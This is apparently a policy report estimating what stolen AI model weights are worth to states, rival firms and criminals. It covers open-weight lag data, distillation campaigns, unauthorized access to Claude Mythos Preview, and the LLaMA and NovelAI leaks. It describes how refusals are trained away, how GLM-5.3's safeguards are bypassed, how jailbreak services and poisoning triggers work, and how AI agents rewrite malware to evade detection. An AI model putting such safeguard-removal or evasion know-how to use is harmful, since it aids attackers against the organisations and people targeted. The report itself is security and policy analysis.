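*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures for general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day a public closed model reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models from different years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

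Epoch AI made the same kind of comparison for every day from January to late May 2026, using its own index of many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the uncertainty in their scores made that plausible. If the open model must score strictly higher, the average lag is six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can finish. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length of tasks models could handle was doubling about every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of about 4.4 months.

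Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested the hacking skill of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. CAISI also tested its general ability. Later models are covered in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an Epoch AI index of hacking benchmarks, and in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

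| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best one each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability and hacking | GLM-5.2 | 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
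| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking in simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability, but Epoch AI's two figures suggest the opposite. It is therefore unclear whether open models gain hacking skill faster or slower than other skills.

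The true gap is probably wider than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that this estimate may be unreliable because private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may serve them badly, as several did with Kimi K2.

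Raschka and Epoch AI compare only models that the public can use. A developer may have had a stronger model in-house for months, and a thief would most want that model.

### How the added value decays

Suppose a thief steals a closed model on the day it goes on sale, when it is 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, the average gap in early 2026. Open models gain 2 points a month, so they catch up in four months. The thief's lead averages 4 points over that time, which makes 16 point-months, where one point-month means using a model one point better for one month.

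If the engineers need a month to get the model working, the thief starts with a 6-point lead that shrinks to zero over three months, for a total of 9 point-months. If they need two months, the total is only 4 point-months. Compared with no delay, a two-month delay halves the time the thief is ahead but removes three-quarters of the added value, because the lead is largest at the beginning.

If the thief takes the same model three months before its release, the lead starts at 14 points and lasts seven months, so the theft is worth three times as much. But if the thief can buy access once the model goes on sale, the added value ends that day.

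| Delay before first use | Stolen on release day | Stolen three months earlier | Stolen three months earlier by someone who could buy access at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 49 | 33 |
| 1 month | 9 | 36 | 20 |
| 2 months | 4 | 25 | 9 |
| 3 months | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 months | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Real progress is less smooth than this, because open models improve in jumps and many tasks have a threshold. If the stolen model can break into a certain kind of network and no open model can, its lead adds the same value every month until an open model can do it too, and nothing after that. A two-month delay in a four-month window then removes half the added value.

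Claude Mythos 5's lead in hacking lasted about five months. Anthropic released it in June 2026, and by December AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from the model before publishing the weights, but this evidently did not prevent it from catching up. Someone who stole Mythos 5 in June and took two months to get it running would have had about three months before anyone could download a model as good at these attacks.

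The thief can benefit from those three months long after they end. A spy agency that uses a short lead to get into a ministry's network may still have access a year later, when the model it used is out of date.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer that can't steal a model can still buy its answers and train on them, a practice called distillation. The US National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI gave the most detailed official account of it in a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not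 merely a supplement".

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka, Fable 5 was available from 9 June, and Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights at the end of July. If the agencies are right, a rival's model gained some of Fable 5's capabilities within about seven weeks, which is as long as a thief might need just to get stolen weights running.

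Some other details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and well after V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four things a developer can get from a stronger model: new training examples, worked reasoning, help with cleaning data, and grades for its own model's attempts. None of this requires the weights. Distillation also frees up the developer's own chips, because American data centres generate the answers.

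CNAS cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI put the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek reportedly used to fine-tune R1, but a third is only about 8 to 21 times as many. Dividing the total equally among the three firms is also misleading, because MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

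These totals show how much effort the companies put in, but not how much their models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this could cost. CNAS still considers the evidence strong enough to act on, partly because companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to keep paying for something that didn't work. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show that distillation is the core of their strategy.

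People closer to the dispute also disagree. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, a US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

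Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled OpenAI's o1 on a small scale. They selected about 5,000 of its answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation transfers the skills that the buyer asks about and the provider is willing to demonstrate. The skills the agencies say Moonshot targeted include software engineering and mathematics, but not hacking, which American providers try to block. This may be why Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than one would expect from its general scores. In a British and American test published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models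 reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Moonshot may also have focused on other skills. Its next model did much better, so Moonshot was soon able to develop whatever distillation had left out.

A thief with the weights gets the token probabilities, the hidden reasoning and the skills the provider blocks. The provider also can't tamper with the stolen copy's answers. The three US agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, and Lohn mentions that leaked Anthropic code already contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy Anthropic's product.

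But a company can repeat distillation with every new model, whereas a thief would have to break in again. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Distillation is also legally safer. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but Lohn told Congress's commission that it isn't certain whether distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. Stealing a released model would therefore add fairly little for a company that can distil it, but distillation gives no access to a model that the developer keeps to itself.

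### Using the model on someone else's computers

People can also use a restricted model by getting into a system that already has access to it. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its hacking capabilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, based on an unnamed person and documentation its reporters had seen.

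*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had used the model continuously since, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Despite the headline, nobody reported that the weights had leaked.

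For a group this small, access was probably worth more than the weights file would have been. To run a model the size of the reference model at a useful speed, the members would have had to rent two servers for about $2,600 a day and find someone who could make the software work. With access, they used a working copy on hardware that other people had paid for and maintained, and they could start at once, while the model's lead was largest.

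Access has drawbacks that matter more to a spy agency than to curious forum members. The developer can end it at any time, which would halt any operation the intruder had built around the model. The developer or its partner may also keep records of every request, which could reveal the intruder's targets. The intruder can't train away any refusals or remove any filters. Heavy use is likely to attract attention, so access is poorly suited to running thousands of agents.

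David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online forum had got into Mythos Preview, China already had too. It is plausible that China had used the model, since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The forum's access is much weaker evidence that China had stolen the weights, because using a partner's access is far easier than copying terabytes from the developer's own servers. A state with covert access could have tested what Mythos Preview could do without stealing it. Models that only the developer's own staff use are harder to reach this way.

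Ordinary paid access is even easier, and a stolen model has to compete with its low price. AISI's simulated attacks used up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A day's rent for the two servers would pay for about 30 runs with Opus or more than 2,000 with V4-Pro. Someone who can't afford that can run a small model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models that run on a consumer graphics card match leading models released no more than a year earlier.

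### Whether open models make theft pointless

Stealing a closed model may not be worth the trouble if open-weight models are nearly as good. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap, so restricting Mythos no longer kept comparable skills from malicious users. Another state might pay more than $100 million for a leading model's weights, but Banerjee doubts that the weights have much financial value if open models are only a couple of months behind.

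GLM-5.3 supports this view. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and promotes its own stricter safeguards, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Epoch AI then found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Because the model's weights are open, a criminal group would not need to steal them to do the same.

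But Uren's claim was premature for longer attacks. GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June, reached only step 11 of the 32-step attack on which the leading American models averaged 28.5. Some early comparisons may also have understated Mythos Preview's lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 seemed to match it partly because both models scored near the maximum on the benchmarks used, and partly because some tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview. On harder tests, the April version was much better at developing exploits.

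Mythos Preview's hacking skill was more useful to an attacker in April than the same skill was in September. While Anthropic restricted the model, the company's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox. Someone who stole the model in April could have searched for the same flaws before anyone repaired them. By the time GLM-5.3 offered similar skills to everyone, many of the best targets were presumably gone.

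The leading closed models still had an advantage in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest simulated network, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had completed the institute's hardest one with their safeguards off. Unlike a paying customer, someone who steals the weights can turn the safeguards off.

Lohn's account of China's mixed motives suggests that the value of stolen weights differs even within one country. Companies that compete with cheap, good-enough models gain little from owning the best one. The government may also distrust foreign models. It worries that developers can build their own views into them or plant hidden triggers, and Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant one. A stolen model could also contain a trigger, but unlike an American service, it could not be cut off in a crisis.

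In April, Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind. An intelligence agency with no other way to examine a model like Mythos gains from even a few months' lead, especially if nobody outside the agency knows it has the model.

Lohn adds that the AI companies were holding a backlog of thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities, which made them even more attractive targets. An intruder who reached such a list might gain more from stealing it than from stealing the weights. The file would be tiny, and an attacker could start using it the same day without accelerators, though each entry would lose its value as soon as someone fixed the flaw.

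## The same stolen model in four pairs of hands

Even within one country, stolen weights can be worth a lot to an intelligence agency and little to a company. Suppose four thieves each get the reference model's 2-terabyte file, with its tokenizer and settings but without the code that runs it. A state laboratory has 10,000 H200s, a rival firm has 2,000, a state without a frontier laboratory has 192 and a criminal group has none. These numbers are illustrative.

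### A state laboratory

The laboratory could have one copy running within days if the model's design resembles a published one, or within months if it doesn't. The laboratory's chips could then hold 625 copies, or nearly 12,000 agents with long conversations. Removing the model's refusals would take perhaps another week.

Of the four thieves, the laboratory is best placed to make the model more capable. Its chips could train the model on another trillion tokens in about 42 hours, and a project in proportion to Cursor's Composer 2 would take about three and a half months. The laboratory would still need data and experienced staff, and training on Huawei chips might fail, as DeepSeek's did.

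The state's hackers could put the stolen model to use quickly because some already work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and software that calls one of those needs few changes to call a stolen one. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to do reconnaissance and develop malware. Volume is a poor measure of success, though. Taiwan logged about 2.6 million intrusion attempts a day on government networks in 2025, and Lee found that people there mentioned such numbers without alarm.

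Agents could also relieve a shortage of skilled hackers. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, Russian spies planted hidden access in 18,000 organisations but installed malware in only a little over 200. RAND's Sella Nevo said in an interview that a person controlled each of those attacks by hand (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Labour wasn't the only limit, because the spies picked the targets they cared about and a larger operation would have been easier to detect. But a state with thousands of agents could at least have searched many more of those networks.

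Civilian industry would be harder to supply. A service for 100 million people would need about 93,000 H200s, nine times what the laboratory has. Sharing the model with many companies would also make the theft hard to hide, and Banerjee expects exposure to damage diplomatic relations.

### A state without a frontier laboratory

With 192 H200s, the second state could run 12 copies of the model, enough for 228 agents with long conversations. Renting the chips would cost about $11.6 million a year at the late-November price. The state would probably need months to find engineers and get the model working well, but it could then remove the model's refusals with the chips it has. It could not train the model further, because that takes about 32,000 GB of memory and the chips have 27,000 GB in total.

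A state with few AI researchers may still be able to use a stolen model for espionage. The best evidence comes from Russia, which has no laboratory near the frontier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude to automate much of its espionage against Ukrainian and European targets. Anthropic's identification is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, the spies behind the SolarWinds hack. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote and retested it until the software no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. It stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government and a drone maker's software for interpreting camera images.

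This group managed without stolen weights, but a stolen copy would have hidden its activity from Anthropic and let it train the model to stop refusing requests. In another case in the report, a Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

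A better model would help less with propaganda, because propaganda campaigns usually lack readers. Anthropic found that most of the influence campaigns it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement. One advertising company published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites and got hardly any visible response. The campaigns with the widest reach used state radio and television, which stolen weights can't give to a government that lacks them.

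In 2024 Nevo thought that stealing a model might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate now seems too high for the economy of a state like this one, because open-weight models are only two to seven months behind the best closed models. A ministry that wants to translate documents or write software can download an open-weight model.

### A rival firm

The firm's 2,000 chips could hold 125 copies, and its engineers could probably get them running nearly as fast as the state laboratory. Its programmers could use the copies, and it could train its next model on the outputs, but it would have difficulty selling anything.

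American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model should qualify. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue anyone who acquires or uses a trade secret knowing it was stolen, including a firm that buys the weights from hackers. A court can order the firm to stop and, if the theft was wilful and malicious, award extra damages of up to twice the ordinary amount. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime.

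The owner's position is weaker if the secret gets out through its own carelessness. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) warns that the systems companies use to release software can spread proprietary information in minutes. This happened to Anthropic in 2026. According to 9to5Google, an update to its programming agent, Claude Code, included a file that exposed 512,000 lines of the harness's code, but apparently no weights. A developer named Sigrid Jin rewrote the core of the harness in another programming language before sunrise. wshoffner's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* argues that Anthropic can't stop the rewrite because copyright protects particular code and not the ideas behind it. That is a blogger's opinion, and a court might consider how closely Jin followed the original.

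A firm cannot disguise a stolen model by quickly rewriting its 2 trillion weights. The nearest equivalent is to train a different model on the stolen model's outputs. A firm that did this would be in a worse legal position than one that bought the outputs, because the owner could still sue over the theft.

The owner would first have to find out. Banerjee suggests that developers train a model to give a hidden response only after a secret phrase, then send that phrase to any suspicious new model. If the right response is a particular eight-digit number, an unrelated model would guess it about once in 100 million tries, so a match would be close to proof. The thief doesn't know the phrase and so can't easily check whether fine-tuning has removed the response. But a firm could block strange outputs, and the test doesn't work if outsiders can't send the model questions. A developer can also compare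 published weights, as Unemployment Labs did with Kimi K3.1-Pro.

Keeping the model in-house avoids these tests, but staff who know about the theft could still reveal it. Nevo calculated that if 50 employees at the company that owns the weights have access, and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody does is about 36%. By the same calculation, if 50 employees at a firm hiding a theft know where the model came from, and each has a 98% chance of keeping quiet, there is nearly a two-thirds chance that somebody talks.

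Banerjee also doubts that a thief could make money by selling access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The worked examples partly support this. Running separate copies on pairs of servers costs the firm about $15 per million tokens, three times RAND's estimate for an established provider. If it runs one copy across 320 chips, it can serve about 4,200 long conversations at once at 20 tokens per second each, and the cost falls to about $7. A competent firm could come fairly close to an established provider's costs, and the risk of a lawsuit is probably the larger obstacle.

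That risk depends on where the firm does business. An American court order matters much less to a firm whose customers and assets are all in a country that won't enforce it. Such a firm might sell the model at home under another name, but it would have trouble expanding abroad.

### A criminal group

Criminals already use AI heavily, but mostly through models that someone else runs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for exceptions by searching 16,106 listings on three criminal forums for the names of open models without safeguards, and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted finished applications such as WormGPT, which was said to run on a model with 6 billion parameters. The reference model is more than 300 times as large as that. Most of the other listings shared instructions for building a local application.

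Rapid7 (2026) found that services sold as criminal AI models usually depend on commercial models, tricks for getting round safeguards or fine-tuned open-weight models. One called Kriminal, which costs up to $99 a month, is advertised as not being "a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but its code shows that it runs on xAI's Grok, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* likewise describes a market built around breaking the safeguards of commercial models.

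There is some evidence on the other side. Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* reports that the security firm Group-IB found several vendors selling self-hosted criminal models. Prices started at $30 a month, and the vendors had over 1,000 users in total. A thousand subscribers at that price would bring in $30,000 a month, while renting two servers for the reference model costs about $79,000, so these services presumably use much smaller models.

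Criminals who try to run their own models tend to be disappointed. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum users estimating the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and warning that the models "hallucinate a lot". One seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". The complaint about quality wouldn't apply to a stolen frontier model, but the model would be far harder to run. $50,000 would rent the two servers for only 19 days.

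Stealing access is much easier than stealing weights. Krebs on Security (2024) described attackers who found companies' Amazon cloud credentials online and used them to run language models at the owners' expense. The victims had not turned on full logging, so they couldn't see what the attackers were asking. By 2026, stolen access had become a trade. Anthropic describes criminals who search phone apps, public code and websites for API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid model, and then use or sell the keys. Using a stolen key gives them free computing and makes their attack look like the owner's activity.

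Anthropic's report describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, used such access to break into a software provider and take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that states now differ from other attackers mainly in intent, because AI gives both the same advanced capabilities.

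*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts in criminal forums and chat channels and found little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Beginners got little from coding assistants because ready-made attack scripts were easier to use, and most of the benefit went to people who were already skilled. The clearest changes were in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake accounts and manipulating search results.

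Both accounts can be right because they cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied the ordinary underground and left out states and serious organised crime. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, some of which came after the study. Check Point Research adds that capable criminals leave few traces on open forums. A few groups may therefore be able to use a frontier model very well even though most criminals can't.

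Those few also have a reason to want better models than they can easily get. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the models the criminals used. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The same group had earlier demanded $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. One such payment would cover more than a year's rent for one copy of the reference model.

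### What each could do alone

The table assumes that each thief works alone, apart from renting or buying chips. The times could be shorter if the thief is familiar with the model's design, and considerably longer if not.

| Thief | In a week | In six months | Never, without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Run a first copy, and perhaps hundreds if the design is familiar | Run 12,000 or more agents without refusals; train the model further or use it to teach its own | Run as many agents as a developer with far more chips; recover the original data and methods from the file |
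| State without a frontier laboratory | Study the file and prepare servers | Run about 12 copies without refusals for hacking and intelligence work | Build a more capable successor; supply a national economy |
| Rival firm | Run a first copy if the design is familiar | Run 125 copies in-house; train its own model on the outputs | Sell the model openly, without legal risk, where the owner can sue |
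| Criminal group | Probably nothing, except offer the file for sale | Run one copy on rented servers if it has a skilled engineer | Serve a mass market; train the model on a large scale |

But thieves sometimes have help. In 2022 and 2023, volunteers made two leaked models usable for many people who could not have got them running themselves.

### How strangers got NovelAI's model running

NovelAI sold subscriptions to an AI writing service and had adapted Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, for its customers. In early October 2022, a user of the forum 4chan obtained the adapted model through an exploit on the code-hosting site GitHub, and copies spread across the internet, according to Analytics India Magazine. This was a theft of weights, although the International AI Safety Report says that nobody had publicly documented a confirmed one. The report may have left it out because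 the model was small and far from the frontier.

Most of the software needed to run the leaked model already existed. A developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 had made a popular free program for using Stable Diffusion, and volunteers began adapting it to reproduce NovelAI's images. *NovelAI Tutorial* (aiamiauthor, 2022) logs their progress. On 8 October, the leaked model's pictures still differed from those on NovelAI's own service. By the next day, there was a step-by-step guide that no longer required users to edit any code. The steps were mostly moving files into the right folders and changing one setting.

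The volunteers checked their work by giving both versions the same description and the same random seed, the number that determines the image's starting point. One drawing method kept producing a different picture until they added a fixed number, 31337, to part of the random process. Another setting made the program skip the last layer of the part that processes the description. NovelAI itself described that change when it published an account of its improvements days after the leak.

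Some of this help came from the stolen code. The head of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said NovelAI's code had been taken from its system (imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*). NovelAI accused AUTOMATIC1111 of using the code, while Analytics India Magazine says AUTOMATIC1111's code came out first. Stability AI banned the developer from its chat server under a "strict no-support policy for stolen code" but left the program on GitHub.

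Legal action against the copies came slowly. Anlatan (2022), the company that runs NovelAI, sent GitHub a takedown notice, which GitHub published on 30 November. The notice concerned a version for computers with little graphics memory that came with some of the company's private server code. It listed 23 further copies. The company had already caught the same user once.

### LLaMA in ten days

Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and a link to the whole package appeared on 4chan a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Whoever leaked it had accidentally included the personal download link Meta had sent them. shawwn (2023), an independent researcher, found the link, downloaded the files directly from Meta's servers and was testing the model within about half an hour. Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn publicising it. shawwn then spent 90 minutes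 copying everything to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads.

Meta's own code made LLaMA easy to start, but its default settings made the model hard to judge. They made its word choices too random and did nothing to stop it repeating itself, so early users decided that it was bad. Most users had no idea that the settings were at fault. But shawwn recognised the problem and changed the settings, a fix that could help everyone, and got output that seemed close to GPT-3's.

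Hardware was the next obstacle. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program that ran a compressed version of the model on a MacBook. It was "hacked in an evening", according to the notes to *llama.cpp* (2023). Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes running the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop that night. By 12 March it was running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and by 13 March on a phone. The phone took 26 seconds per token, so a 100-token reply would have taken about 43 minutes.

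Adapting the model was quick too. Also on 13 March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples to follow instructions (Willison, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, 2023). Alpaca cost less than $600 to make. The researchers took down their public demo on 21 March because of hosting costs and weak content filters, but left the code online, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). By early April, volunteers had made llama.cpp load the model 100 times faster with half the memory, according to Justine (2023), one of the volunteers.

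Both leaks show that a thief's skill can matter very little once someone else has written good software. But the leaks make the task look easier than it would be with the reference model. Volunteers already knew both designs, and Meta had planned to release LLaMA openly, according to Nevo. Both models were also small. Gerganov's method shrank the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to just under 8 GB, whereas the reference model would still take up 1,000 GB at the same precision. Thousands of people could help with LLaMA because they could run it at home.

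The volunteers could help only because the models were public. A criminal group could publish the reference model and hope that strangers would write the software, but it would give up any chance of selling the file. Defenders would get the model at the same time, and the owner would know about the theft.

### Selling, renting and hiring

A criminal group that can't run the model could sell it to someone who can. Banerjee thinks a state might pay $100 million, at least 40 times what the Russian-speaking group demanded for its victim's data, but expects only countries in the race for advanced AI to be interested. A buyer would also want proof that the file was genuine, which is hard to give without running the model or handing over part of the file. A sale would move the weights from the thief least able to use them to one of the most able, so a state laboratory could have a leading model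 without having carried out the theft.

Chips are easy to rent in small numbers, and the group needs only two servers. It could pay for them through a front company or try to use a hijacked cloud account, as criminals already do to reach hosted models. It would probably lose a hijacked account quickly, because 16 H200s add about $110 an hour to the owner's bill. Renting also helps a state without a laboratory, but thousands of chips are much harder to rent unnoticed. The November export rule makes renting them harder still for Chinese customers.

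Skilled people are for hire as well. ReliaQuest found specialists on criminal forums offering to build deepfake software, AI call centres and systems that let a model search documents. None of this is as hard as serving a 2-trillion-parameter model, but one capable engineer might be enough to run a single copy. States also hire contractors. Lee describes one in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Anthropic tracked another Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose members were computing undergraduates. The group used Claude to look for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

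The harness is even easier to borrow. Several of the groups in Anthropic's report used PentAGI, a free framework for hacking with AI agents, or software derived from it. Lee reports that the tool used in a four-day attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 combined two open-source frameworks, ran up to eight agents and got into at least 85 accounts. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* reports that copies of Claude Code's leaked source code also kept spreading despite Anthropic's takedown requests.

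AI agents may soon replace some of the engineers a thief lacks. Check Point Research describes VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware made by one developer who wrote detailed specifications and had a commercial AI agent do the programming. It looked like the work of several teams over many months. The plan allowed 30 weeks for three teams, and the agent produced more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. Nobody ran the project with three teams, so the time saved is an estimate. The developer also knew the subject very well.

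Serving a model is different work from writing malware. The closest direct evidence on whether AI can help with it is an agent that helped the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute speed up its software for Huawei's chips, supervised by experts who knew the model's design. This kind of work suits an agent because it can test whether its code runs and how fast, but without reference scores it might not detect that the model's answers are slightly wrong.

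With all this help, a criminal group could plausibly run one copy and remove its refusals, the first and third of the five steps, in weeks instead of months. It could then do almost as much as the state without a laboratory, though that state could run more copies and wouldn't have to hide from its own police. Neither could easily borrow the chips and experienced team needed to extend the model, so that is the step where the others would find it hardest to catch up with the state laboratory.

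### Gain to the thief and harm to others

The state laboratory gains the most economically and the criminal group the least, unless the group finds a buyer. Harm doesn't follow the same order. Rodriguez and Harris asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the developer releases something better. Nevo agreed that this mattered for competition between countries, but was more worried about someone using a model "to do something terrible", which a newer model elsewhere would not prevent. But defences can improve over time, so an old model may become less dangerous even if its abilities stay the same.

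One stolen copy of a model is enough to do a lot of damage. The daily rent for two servers could cover about 16 attacks at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network. Many attempts on defended networks would fail, but a successful attack on a hospital could do harm far greater than the ransom.

People who don't want money may need even less. Anthropic describes one French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 political parties, media outlets and related organisations using stolen API keys. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions and built a search engine to look people up by name. This would have little economic value, but it could endanger the people in the records.

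The activist used an ordinary commercial model, so this harm didn't depend on stolen weights. A stolen frontier model would add stronger hacking skills, but not everything an attack needs. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, Nevo's main worry, would still need materials, a laboratory and people who could do the work. Anthropic's cases also show that more automation doesn't always mean more harm, since a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

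## How security rules account for what a thief could do

A developer has to decide in advance which thieves to protect each model against, because some thieves could do far more harm with stolen weights than others could. Protecting every model against the most capable states would be expensive and slow down the researchers who work with the weights.

The ability to steal a model and the ability to use it often rise together, since a state with a leading laboratory usually has good hackers too. But a thief may also have one without the other. A planner could estimate the risk from each thief like this:

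expected harm = chance of stealing the file × chance that someone then uses it × harm if they do

RAND's security levels address the chance of theft. They correspond to the levels on its scale of attackers' operational capacity (OC), so a company at security level 4 should be able to stop most OC4 operations, whatever the thieves want the weights for. Developers then have to decide which level each model needs, and they can consider a thief's ability to use the weights when they do.

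### Which attackers three developers plan for

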